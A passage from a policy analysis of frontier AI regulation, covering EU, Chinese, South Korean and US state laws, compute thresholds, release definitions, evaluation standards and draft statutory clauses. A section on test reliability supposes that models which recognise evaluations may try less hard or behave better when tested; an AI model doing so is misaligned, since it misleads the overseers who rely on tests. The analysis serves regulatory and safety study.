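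The lifecycle wording probably defeats that second argument, because a duty covering the whole lifecycle makes little sense if it starts at release. The better reading is that a company must assess a covered system's risks while developing it. As with California's SB 53, it is less clear that the assessment must include a capability evaluation. Article 32 also does not stop a company from releasing a system after a bad result, or before the minister has received any results.

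Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft of the minister's notice, which specifies which systems need lifecycle safety measures and a submission of results. The Act lets the minister decide how companies fulfil their duties, so a notice could very likely name capability evaluations as part of the assessment.

### Penalties and the grace period

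The Act's fines are small, with a maximum of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a company breaches Article 32, the minister must first investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. For a developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, the order matters more than the fine, because ignoring a government in a major market would hurt its business more.

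The government has also promised not to impose fines until at least 22 January 2027, a year after the Act took effect, and to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The ministry does not appear to have announced any enforcement of Article 32.

### What each country would have to change

China would need to change the content of its tests and extend the gate to published weights. One sentence added to Article 17 of the Measures could do both:

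> Before offering a general-purpose model to the public or publishing its weights, the developer shall complete a security assessment that measures whether the model could materially assist the development of weapons of mass destruction or a serious cyberattack, or could act outside human control.

The duty to evaluate capabilities should be in the Measures because the standard is only recommended. The standard could then describe the tests, which should use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. It would also have to drop percentage pass marks for dangerous capabilities, since even one working answer about a pathogen may be too dangerous. The CAC and its partner agencies could make both changes without the legislature, but an express ban on release without approval would be legally safer in a law or a State Council regulation. Provincial officials who are used to reviewing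 political content would also need help assessing virology tests.

South Korea needs a deadline and an explicit test. Its legislature could add a third item to the duties in Article 32(1):

> before first providing the system to any person outside the business operator, an evaluation of the system's capabilities that could cause mass casualties or serious disruption of essential services.

The existing duty to submit results would then cover the evaluation. To make release depend on it, the Act would also have to prohibit release until the minister had received the results and had a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to object. A ministerial notice could probably require the evaluation but not the delay, because a power to explain how companies fulfil a duty does not obviously include a power to keep their products off the market. The legislature should also attach a fine to the breach itself,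 and make it much larger than the existing fine. Otherwise, a company could release its model first and correct the violation only when the minister ordered it to.

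## Scope language: which models, developers and releases are covered

A duty to test dangerous models achieves little if its definitions exclude those models. Legislators have defined the covered models by training compute, training cost, the developer's revenue, measured capability, or a regulator's decision to designate a model. Most laws combine two or three of these. Legislators also have to define what counts as a release, since the evaluation must come before it, and small differences in wording can decide whether a law applies to a model.

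### Three compute thresholds

The lowest threshold, 10^23 operations, helps decide whether the EU treats a model as general-purpose. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of models with a billion parameters. However, a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify.

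The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 and apply it only to a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably not meet this definition or the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, even if it were very useful for designing viruses.

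### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate the training compute of many language models with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to learn from it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

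6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the states' threshold.

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only a fraction of them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold except the lowest. An outsider who knew the total number of parameters but not the number used per token would calculate 1.2 × 10^26 operations and conclude that every law covered the model.

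The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half of their peak 989 trillion operations per second, or about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The provider may choose either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.1 × 10^25. The state laws specify neither a method nor a margin of error.

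The computing used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training reinforces what led to the better scores. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them. By the same formula, the learning takes 6 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^25 and brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26. The state laws cover this model only if generating the attempts counts as training. It probably does, since their definitions include computing for "reinforcement learning" and the method requires attempts to learn from.

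Synthetic data is data that a model generates for training itself or another model. Under the EU guidelines, a provider must count the compute it used to generate such data, including samples it discarded. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. But it need not count the compute for generating publicly accessible data, so a provider near the threshold could publish its synthetic data and deduct that compute. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data, and a developer could argue that generating data for a model is not the same as training it.

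The guidelines also leave out compute spent on failed experiments, on training the separate models that score attempts, and on evaluations. Leaving out evaluations is sensible because thorough testing could otherwise push a model over the threshold.

### Training cost and developer revenue

A cost threshold is meant to spare universities and small companies. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that the RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined the same two thresholds.

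A cost test is unreliable because prices change. On the chips in the Commission's example, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the training run costs $112 million and the law covers the model, but at $1.50 the run costs $84 million and the same model is exempt. A developer that owns its chips, or rents them at a discount from an investor, can also dispute how much its computing cost. New York has since dropped the test and adopted California's definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState.

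New York also now identifies large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. All three states apply the $500 million test to the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. California's figure was originally $100 million, but legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

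Revenue is easy to check, but it measures a developer's past sales, not the danger of its models. A start-up that has raised $5 billion but has no product is not a large developer. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in March does not become one until the following January. An affiliate's revenue counts only if one company controls the other or the same owner controls both, so a minority investor's revenue does not count.

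### Measured capability and designation

The EU's basic test for systemic risk is capability, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A model qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. A model that qualifies in 2026 might therefore stop qualifying by 2028 because others have overtaken it, even though it would be just as capable of helping someone make a pathogen.

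A provider that wants to rebut the presumption can submit benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. This is a sound rule for deciding scope, since safeguards may fail.

The voluntary US programme set up in June 2026 also defines coverage by capability, but its cyber benchmark is classified, so developers cannot work out for themselves whether a model will count as a "covered frontier model". A binding law would need a published test, or at least a way for developers to find out whether a model is covered before they plan a launch.

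A regulator can also designate a model individually. The European Commission may do this for a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, using criteria that include its size, benchmark results and number of users. Designation can cover a model that a formula misses, but it usually comes too late for a pre-deployment evaluation. The provider has no duty to notify the Commission of such a model, so the Commission may well learn about it only when it is released. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision.

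California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but removed that power from SB 53. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, and only the legislature can adopt them. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

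### Modified and distilled models

In the EU, a provider's own changes to a model do not create a new model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so all of that work counts towards the same total.

Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that means more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this threshold does not apply to the original provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

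If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the same model would become a provider if it could not find out the model's training compute, but not if it could.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A relative threshold is a reasonable measure of how much a company has changed a model, but the most worrying changes, such as removing a model's refusals or training it on a specialised collection of biology papers, can take far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The one-third rule is only indicative, however. The underlying test is whether the modification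 significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could treat a dangerous modification as a new model even if it used little compute.

California counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" the developer later makes, so a developer can't stay below the 10^26 threshold by dividing the work into stages. A model could also cross the threshold months after its release, and the developer would then have to publish a report with the next substantially modified version.

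The clause is less clear when someone else does the fine-tuning. The resulting model arguably qualifies as a frontier model because the original run counts towards its total computing power. But in California and New York, a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and a company that fine-tunes another's model has used only a little. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's text instead refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original run. An Illinois court would probably still follow the other states' approach, but the attorney general could argue that the company doing the fine-tuning is a frontier developer.

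Distillation causes a different problem, because a developer can train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher) and give it much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. Under the EU guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, although the compute used to generate the student's private training data does. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, but the final version has no such clause.

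### What counts as a release

The EU's trigger is "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include offering a model through a programming interface, building it into a chatbot, copying it onto a customer's computers and uploading it for download. None of these examples involves a minimum number of users, so a limited preview for one European customer would probably count, but a preview limited to American partners would not.

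However, if an American partner builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission regards the model as placed on the EU market at that point. The developer is then the provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU. If the developer has excluded EU use, the partner becomes the provider and may have to evaluate the model without access to its weights.

In California and New York, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access does not count if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to secure their own software, so giving them access was very likely deployment, although the public could not buy the model. Another company might describe a similar programme as a beta test and claim the exception. Illinois also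 exempts access for researching the model, which should cover a university that studies how the model behaves, but not one that uses it to study cancer.

The state laws cover internal use only in part. A safety framework must address models used "extensively" inside the company, but the laws don't define that word. The transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model to a "third party", which the laws don't define either. A laboratory owned by a large company could argue that giving access to even 100,000 of its parent's employees is not deployment, because the parent is an affiliate.

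New York and Illinois impose one duty earlier, requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details, and in Illinois the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A legislature that wanted to require testing before internal use could define its trigger similarly.

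### Why publishing the weights is different

If a developer discovers a danger after releasing a model through its own service, it can add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, these measures no longer work, because anyone with a copy can run the model without supervision. An evaluation can therefore prevent the release only if it takes place before the weights are first published.

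The EU and state definitions all include publication. The EU exempts some open-source models from other duties, but not those with systemic risk. There is a gap for models released in stages. Suppose a company offers a model through its own service in March and publishes the weights in June. In the EU, the company placed the model on the market in March, and the June publication is not a new placing on the market, although its duty to assess systemic risk continues. California requires a report before the company deploys a new or substantially modified model, and in June the model is neither. The change from supervised access to permanent public access may therefore not require a new report.

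### Four invented models

The following examples assume that all four models are available in the EU and the three states, and that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect. The federal example is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations.

Model A has a trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens, so its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its developer earns $20 billion a year and has published the weights. Model B took 4 × 10^25 operations to train and comes from a company with revenue of $200 million. Model C is a 30-billion-parameter model that a small company distilled from A, and it outscores most virologists on questions about laboratory work. Model D is a version of A that another company fine-tuned for drug discovery, using 10^24 operations.

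| Model | EU, systemic risk | California | New York | Illinois | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large model, rich developer | Yes: over 10^25 | Yes: over 10^26 and $500 million | Yes: same test | Yes: same test | Yes: over 10^26 |
| B: mid-sized developer | Yes: over 10^25 | No: under 10^26 | No: under 10^26 | No: under 10^26 | No: under 10^26 |
| C: distilled, strong in biology | Only if designated | No: under 10^26 | No: under 10^26 | No: under 10^26 | No: under 10^26 |
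| D: third party's fine-tune of A | Probably not: under a third of A's compute | Probably not: its maker used too little compute | Probably not: same wording | Probably not: less clear wording | Arguably: its maker modified a covered system |

Model C is the most troubling case. If it was trained on a trillion tokens generated by A, its training took 1.8 × 10^23 operations and generating the data took another 2 × 10^24. The total is about a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At $2 per chip-hour, that much compute costs roughly $2.4 million, so even the distillation clause in the first version of New York's law would not have covered C. The European Commission could designate C, but probably only after noticing it on the market.

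Model D's maker built on another company's model. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. D's maker did train a model, but it didn't use enough compute itself to qualify as a frontier developer. The federal bill appears to treat anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system as its developer, which could include D's maker.

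In the EU, the developer of A may have to consider models like D when it assesses A. The Commission justified the one-third rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

### Compute, company or capability

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training begins, while there is still time to prepare the tests. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable basis at present. California's Department of Technology must consider whether a definition is simple, whether a developer can apply it in advance, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria and poorly on the last, because companies seldom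 publish the figures outsiders would need.

A fixed training-compute threshold also becomes outdated. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those will be unremarkable by then. Meanwhile, better training methods and distillation produce dangerous skills with less compute. A model can also perform better when it spends longer on each answer, which training compute doesn't reflect. Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models but miss more of the dangerous ones.

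A developer-based trigger avoids counting operations for each model. It can apply to everything a company builds, including models it uses only internally, and the company can't avoid coverage by splitting its work among several smaller models. Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as how well it protects its model weights. The original FRONTIER Act uses revenue and AI spending to decide which developers need a licensed verifier. But a purely developer-based law would exempt the small company behind Model C, and could require a large retailer to run biological tests on a model that recommends products.

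A capability trigger requires evaluations only of models with dangerous capabilities. This targets the danger itself, but it is circular, because a developer has to evaluate its model to find out whether the requirement applies. A developer that never tests its model can truthfully say that it knows of no dangerous capability. Requiring an evaluation when the developer "knows or should know" of the danger helps a little, but a court would have to decide what the developer should have known, probably after the harm had occurred.

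Forecasts based on smaller models can give an earlier answer, but they are least reliable for skills that emerge unexpectedly. A more practical solution is to require a short, cheap screening test of many models and a full evaluation of those that score highly. The screening duty needs a trigger that doesn't depend on capability. A low compute threshold works well for this because a developer whose model is included unnecessarily faces only a brief test.

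### An illustrative scope clause

The following draft combines these approaches. It could supply the definition of a "covered" model that the worked amendment on impact assessments left open.

> (1) A general-purpose AI model is a covered model if:
>
> (a) its developer has used, or plans to use, more than 10^25 operations to train it;
>
> (b) it exceeds the reference score on a screening test published by the authority; or
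>
> (c) the authority has designated it in a written decision that gives reasons.
>
> (2) Before releasing a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^23 operations, the developer must run the screening tests on a version that does not refuse requests.
>
> (3) The developer must count all operations that it, or anyone acting for it, used to improve the model's capabilities, including by reinforcement learning and by generating training data, whether or not the data are public.
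>
> (4) A person who modifies another developer's covered model becomes the developer of a new covered model if a reasonable developer would expect the modification to increase the model's capabilities in an area of harm listed in this Act.
>
> (5) Each of the following is a release:
>
> (a) first giving any person outside the developer, including an affiliate, access to the model for any purpose other than testing it;
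>
> (b) first letting employees use the model for work other than developing or testing it; and
>
> (c) first publishing the model's weights, even if the model is already available in another form.

Paragraph (1)(a) uses the EU's compute threshold, so a developer that sells in both jurisdictions makes one calculation. The words "plans to use" bring a model within the law before training ends. Developers cannot rebut the threshold as they can the EU's presumption, which avoids an argument about a model's capabilities before anyone has tested it. The designation power in (1)(c) is for dangers that neither compute nor the screening tests detect, and the duty to give reasons allows a court to review a designation.

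Paragraph (2) deals with the circularity. At $2 per chip-hour, a model just above 10^23 operations costs about $112,000 to train, so the screening tests must be quick and largely automatic. They use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, as does the capability evaluation in the earlier draft amendment. The phrase "whether or not the data are public" in paragraph (3) removes the incentive to publish synthetic data just to reduce the count.

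Under paragraph (4), whether someone who modifies a model becomes a developer depends on what the modification is likely to do, not on how much compute it takes. A company that adapts a model for drug discovery would have to evaluate the result, while one that adapts it to draft leases would not. Someone who only removes a model's refusals would not become a developer either, because the original capability evaluation already used a version without them.

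Paragraph (5)(a) mentions affiliates so that a laboratory cannot treat its parent company as part of itself. The exception uses "solely" where the state laws use "primary purpose", so a customer preview that also collects feedback would count as a release. Under (5)(b), Anthropic would have had to evaluate Mythos Preview before its staff began using it for ordinary work in February 2026. Paragraph (5)(c) makes publication of the weights a separate event, so a model released in stages is also covered when its weights are published.

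The clause doesn't mention revenue, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A legislature could still use revenue to set fines or to decide who must pay for an outside evaluator.

With this wording, the law would cover Models A and B because of their compute, C because of its screening score, and D because work on drug discovery would predictably improve its biology skills. Whether the law covers C depends entirely on the quality of the screening tests. If they contained no questions about practical laboratory work, C could pass as harmless even though its developer had complied with the law.

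## Content of the duty: what must be tested, how well and when

The state laws mostly leave the developer of a covered model to decide which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test and when to start. The most detailed legal provisions on these questions are in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

### The risks to test for

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the EU Code's list of risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's list, which New York and Illinois have largely copied.

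| | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cyber | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evading its developer's or user's control |
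| Manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or senior decision-makers | Not listed |
| Crimes by the model | Not listed separately | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
| Other risks | The signatory must look for them | No duty to look |
| Minimum harm | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |

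The difference on cyberattacks changes the test itself, because only the Code clearly makes testers measure how much the model helps a human attacker.

The further risks that signatories must look for range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. Such a long list can leave testers with too few resources for each risk, and some of the risks are hard to test for. Testers can at least check whether someone completes a known step towards a biological weapon, but there is no equivalent step for harm to democracy. A short compulsory list and a duty to look for unexpected behaviour would probably work better. The Code already requires some "open-ended testing" for such behaviour.

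The states' casualty figure does little to guide testers, because no test gives its result as a number of deaths. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the figure at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and the final law halved it, which would not have changed any laboratory test.

### From a test result to a harm

California's law counts a risk only if the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase it doesn't define. It most plausibly means that the model makes a real difference to whether an attack succeeds or how bad it is. Without "materially", the law might cover trivial help, such as correcting the attacker's spelling. If the law had said "cause" instead, developers would argue that the attacker caused the harm.

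For weapons, the assistance must also be "expert-level". A model that brings a beginner to the level of a competent student may fall short of that, even though it greatly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. The Code's test, "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", covers this case and is easier to apply, because testers can observe whether beginners get past a step that normally stops them.

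Both phrases require a baseline. Suppose 10% of participants complete a planning task with only the internet and 25% complete it with the model. The model adds 15 percentage points. If the developer instead compares it with last year's model, with which 22% of participants completed the task, the new model adds only three. A developer that always uses its previous model as the baseline can report a series of small increases while the total gain over the internet alone keeps growing.

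California's law partly prevents this, because its exclusion for information available elsewhere does not cover information from a rival's chatbot. The Code is more lenient. It exempts a signatory from some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which the signatory may conclude if the model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater risk. Minor increases in capability may be disregarded. The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared, which slows the drift but may not stop it.

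The developer then compares the result with a threshold. The Code requires measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. The margin for error can decide whether a model counts as having reached a tier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimated in January that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a framework set a tier at eight hours, the central estimate would put the model below it, but the model's true time horizon could be far above it.

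### The Code's evaluation appendix

Appendix 3 requires scientific rigour, which it divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the test setting. This requires large enough samples, repeated runs and questions that were not in the training data. A test has external validity if its result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results under the same conditions.

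The appendix also sets a standard for elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also give it the tools it will probably have in use, so if customers will run the model with a web browser and a coding environment, testers must provide both.

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

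1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model completes a task 5% of the time, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is 5% with one attempt, 23% with five and 92% with fifty. A tester who tries once will usually conclude that the model can't do the task, while an attacker may keep trying. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published practice with the Code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible computing limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Five attempts are better than one, but they would still miss the capability in this example about three times in four.

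Signatories to the Code must test their safeguards under attack, and more thoroughly the more the case for release depends on them. Their report to the AI Office compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the Code in effect requires both a misuse evaluation and a capability evaluation. Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power, and engineers who can find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the model's score.

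The Code's rules on records are far stricter than California's. A signatory must give the AI Office all results relevant to understanding the risk, explain how it ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years. Under California's rules, a developer must publish a summary, may redact trade secrets and security information from it, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

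Some secrecy is unavoidable, but it can prevent outsiders from checking a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence. A law could also give the regulator the full record, even when the public sees only a summary.

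### "State of the art", "reasonable" or set by a regulator

The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology. This goes beyond "best practice", which is whatever developers of these models accept as best, so a signatory can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. However, the standard is uncertain because specialists may disagree about where the forefront is. The Code also allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

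A standard of reasonable care, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, takes account of cost. Courts applying it consider industry custom but need not accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. A court could likewise find that the whole AI industry tests too little, though probably only after an accident.

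If a regulator sets the tests, developers know which tests to run and outsiders can compare the results. But everyone then depends on the regulator's judgment. Under China's national standard, for example, a model can answer every weapons question in the sample and still pass. Regulators may also be slow to replace a test once companies have built their procedures around it.

A statute can make the regulator's tests a minimum and require state-of-the-art methods for any danger those tests don't measure. A general duty of reasonable care works better as a backstop to both requirements than as the only instruction to testers.

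### When to test

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum, so a signatory can try to justify a shorter one. Companies face pressure to test quickly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, while GPT-4 testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

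A minimum testing period also has to specify which version of the model is tested, because four weeks with an early version are of little use if the developer then trains the model further.

Signatories to the Code choose in advance when to run its lighter tests during training, such as after a certain amount of computing or when users first get access. These tests need not meet the standards of Appendix 3. Signatories can use them as an early warning to strengthen security and prepare the full evaluation. California's law has no comparable rule.

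After release, a signatory must update its report if it has reason to believe that its case for release no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a serious incident, and better testing methods. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish a new assessment before the changed version goes on the market. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, which makes the rule workable for a company that updates its models often. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

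California's law lets a large developer explain in its framework which changes are substantial enough to require a new report. A developer that connected an existing model to the internet and gave it ten times as much computing time per answer could argue that it had not modified the model, because the weights were the same. A duty to retest should therefore depend on how much a change is likely to affect what the model can do.

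### How reliable the tests are

Models can often recognise when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked several models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. But if a model tries less hard or behaves better in that situation, the result will be too reassuring. The Code requires signatories to minimise this risk, though nobody can yet show that they have eliminated it.

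Tests also become less useful as models improve. On the pathogen test described in the first section, all 13 models beat the experts, so a threshold at expert level would no longer distinguish between them. METR's software tasks have the same problem. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimated from these tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, called the test set nearly saturated and noted that it contained few very long tasks.

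METR had already enlarged the set that January, from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. According to METR (2026), the revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. If a law had set a threshold in hours, a model could have crossed it because the test changed.

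The human baselines are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that progressing from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Thresholds that rise by equal multiples may therefore represent very unequal gains in ability.

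Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while tidy tasks can make it look more useful than it would be in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's measurements were becoming harder to make while capabilities were growing faster. Time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested, so those people's results can no longer serve as an upper benchmark.

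Scoring the remaining tasks requires human judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Tasks like these leave room to measure further progress, but expert grading is slow and expensive, which makes a four-week test period harder to meet.

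These studies mostly concern software work, which is more relevant to hacking and loss of control than to biology. Still, they suggest that a single score is a poor basis for a precise legal limit, although repeated measurements can show a trend quite reliably.

### Is the science too immature for a law?

A developer could reasonably object that Congress or a state should not require tests whose results may be several times too high or too low. A model that passes a poor test may receive more trust than one that nobody has tested, and the developer may cite the pass in court. Compulsory testing may also take up time that the developer's best researchers could spend inventing better tests.

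A statute can state a lasting duty and leave the methods to a standard that specialists update. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, and AEF-1, a standard for evaluators. A regulator could adopt documents like these and replace them without new legislation. However, an understaffed agency may fail to replace a test that is no longer informative, and the companies with the most expertise have an interest in keeping the standard easy.

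The objection is convincing against a rule that any model scoring below a fixed threshold may be released, but weak against a duty to test well and report the uncertainty, because developers already use the same imperfect tests to decide whether to release models. The law should therefore require careful measurement now but be slow to permit release automatically after a good result.

### An illustrative evaluation clause

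The following invented draft clause combines these choices. It uses "covered model" and "release" as the earlier scope clause defines them.

> (1) Before each release of a covered model, the developer must evaluate whether the model could:
>
> (a) give a person substantial help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, or with a cyberattack on essential services; or
>
> (b) cause harm of similar gravity by acting outside human control.
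>
> The developer must also look for other capabilities that could cause such harm.

The words "give a person substantial help" cover human hackers, whom the state definitions arguably leave out. The final sentence requires the developer to conduct a search, but not to study every effect on society.

> (2) Help is substantial if it makes a person markedly more likely to complete a difficult step in an attack than a similar person who has the internet but no AI model.

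This fixes the baseline, so a developer can't make the added risk look small by comparing each model with the one before it. A court would still have to interpret "markedly", but it could use trial results to do so.

> (3) The testers shall try at least as hard to bring out the model's capabilities as a skilled attacker would, with the tools, time and computing power that such an attacker could obtain. They shall test the model both without its safeguards and with the safeguards planned for release.

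The duty requires more effort as tools become cheaper, even if its text does not change. For models with published weights, only safeguards that users cannot remove count.

> (4) The developer shall follow the authority's published evaluation standard. If the standard does not cover a capability, or can no longer measure it, the developer shall use state-of-the-art methods. The authority shall review the standard every six months. Compliance with the standard does not by itself prove that a model is safe.

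The second sentence deals with tests that are no longer useful and with an authority that falls behind. At METR's latest rate, time horizons more than triple in six months, so that period is not as short as it may sound. The last sentence stops a developer from using a pass on an easy test as a complete defence.

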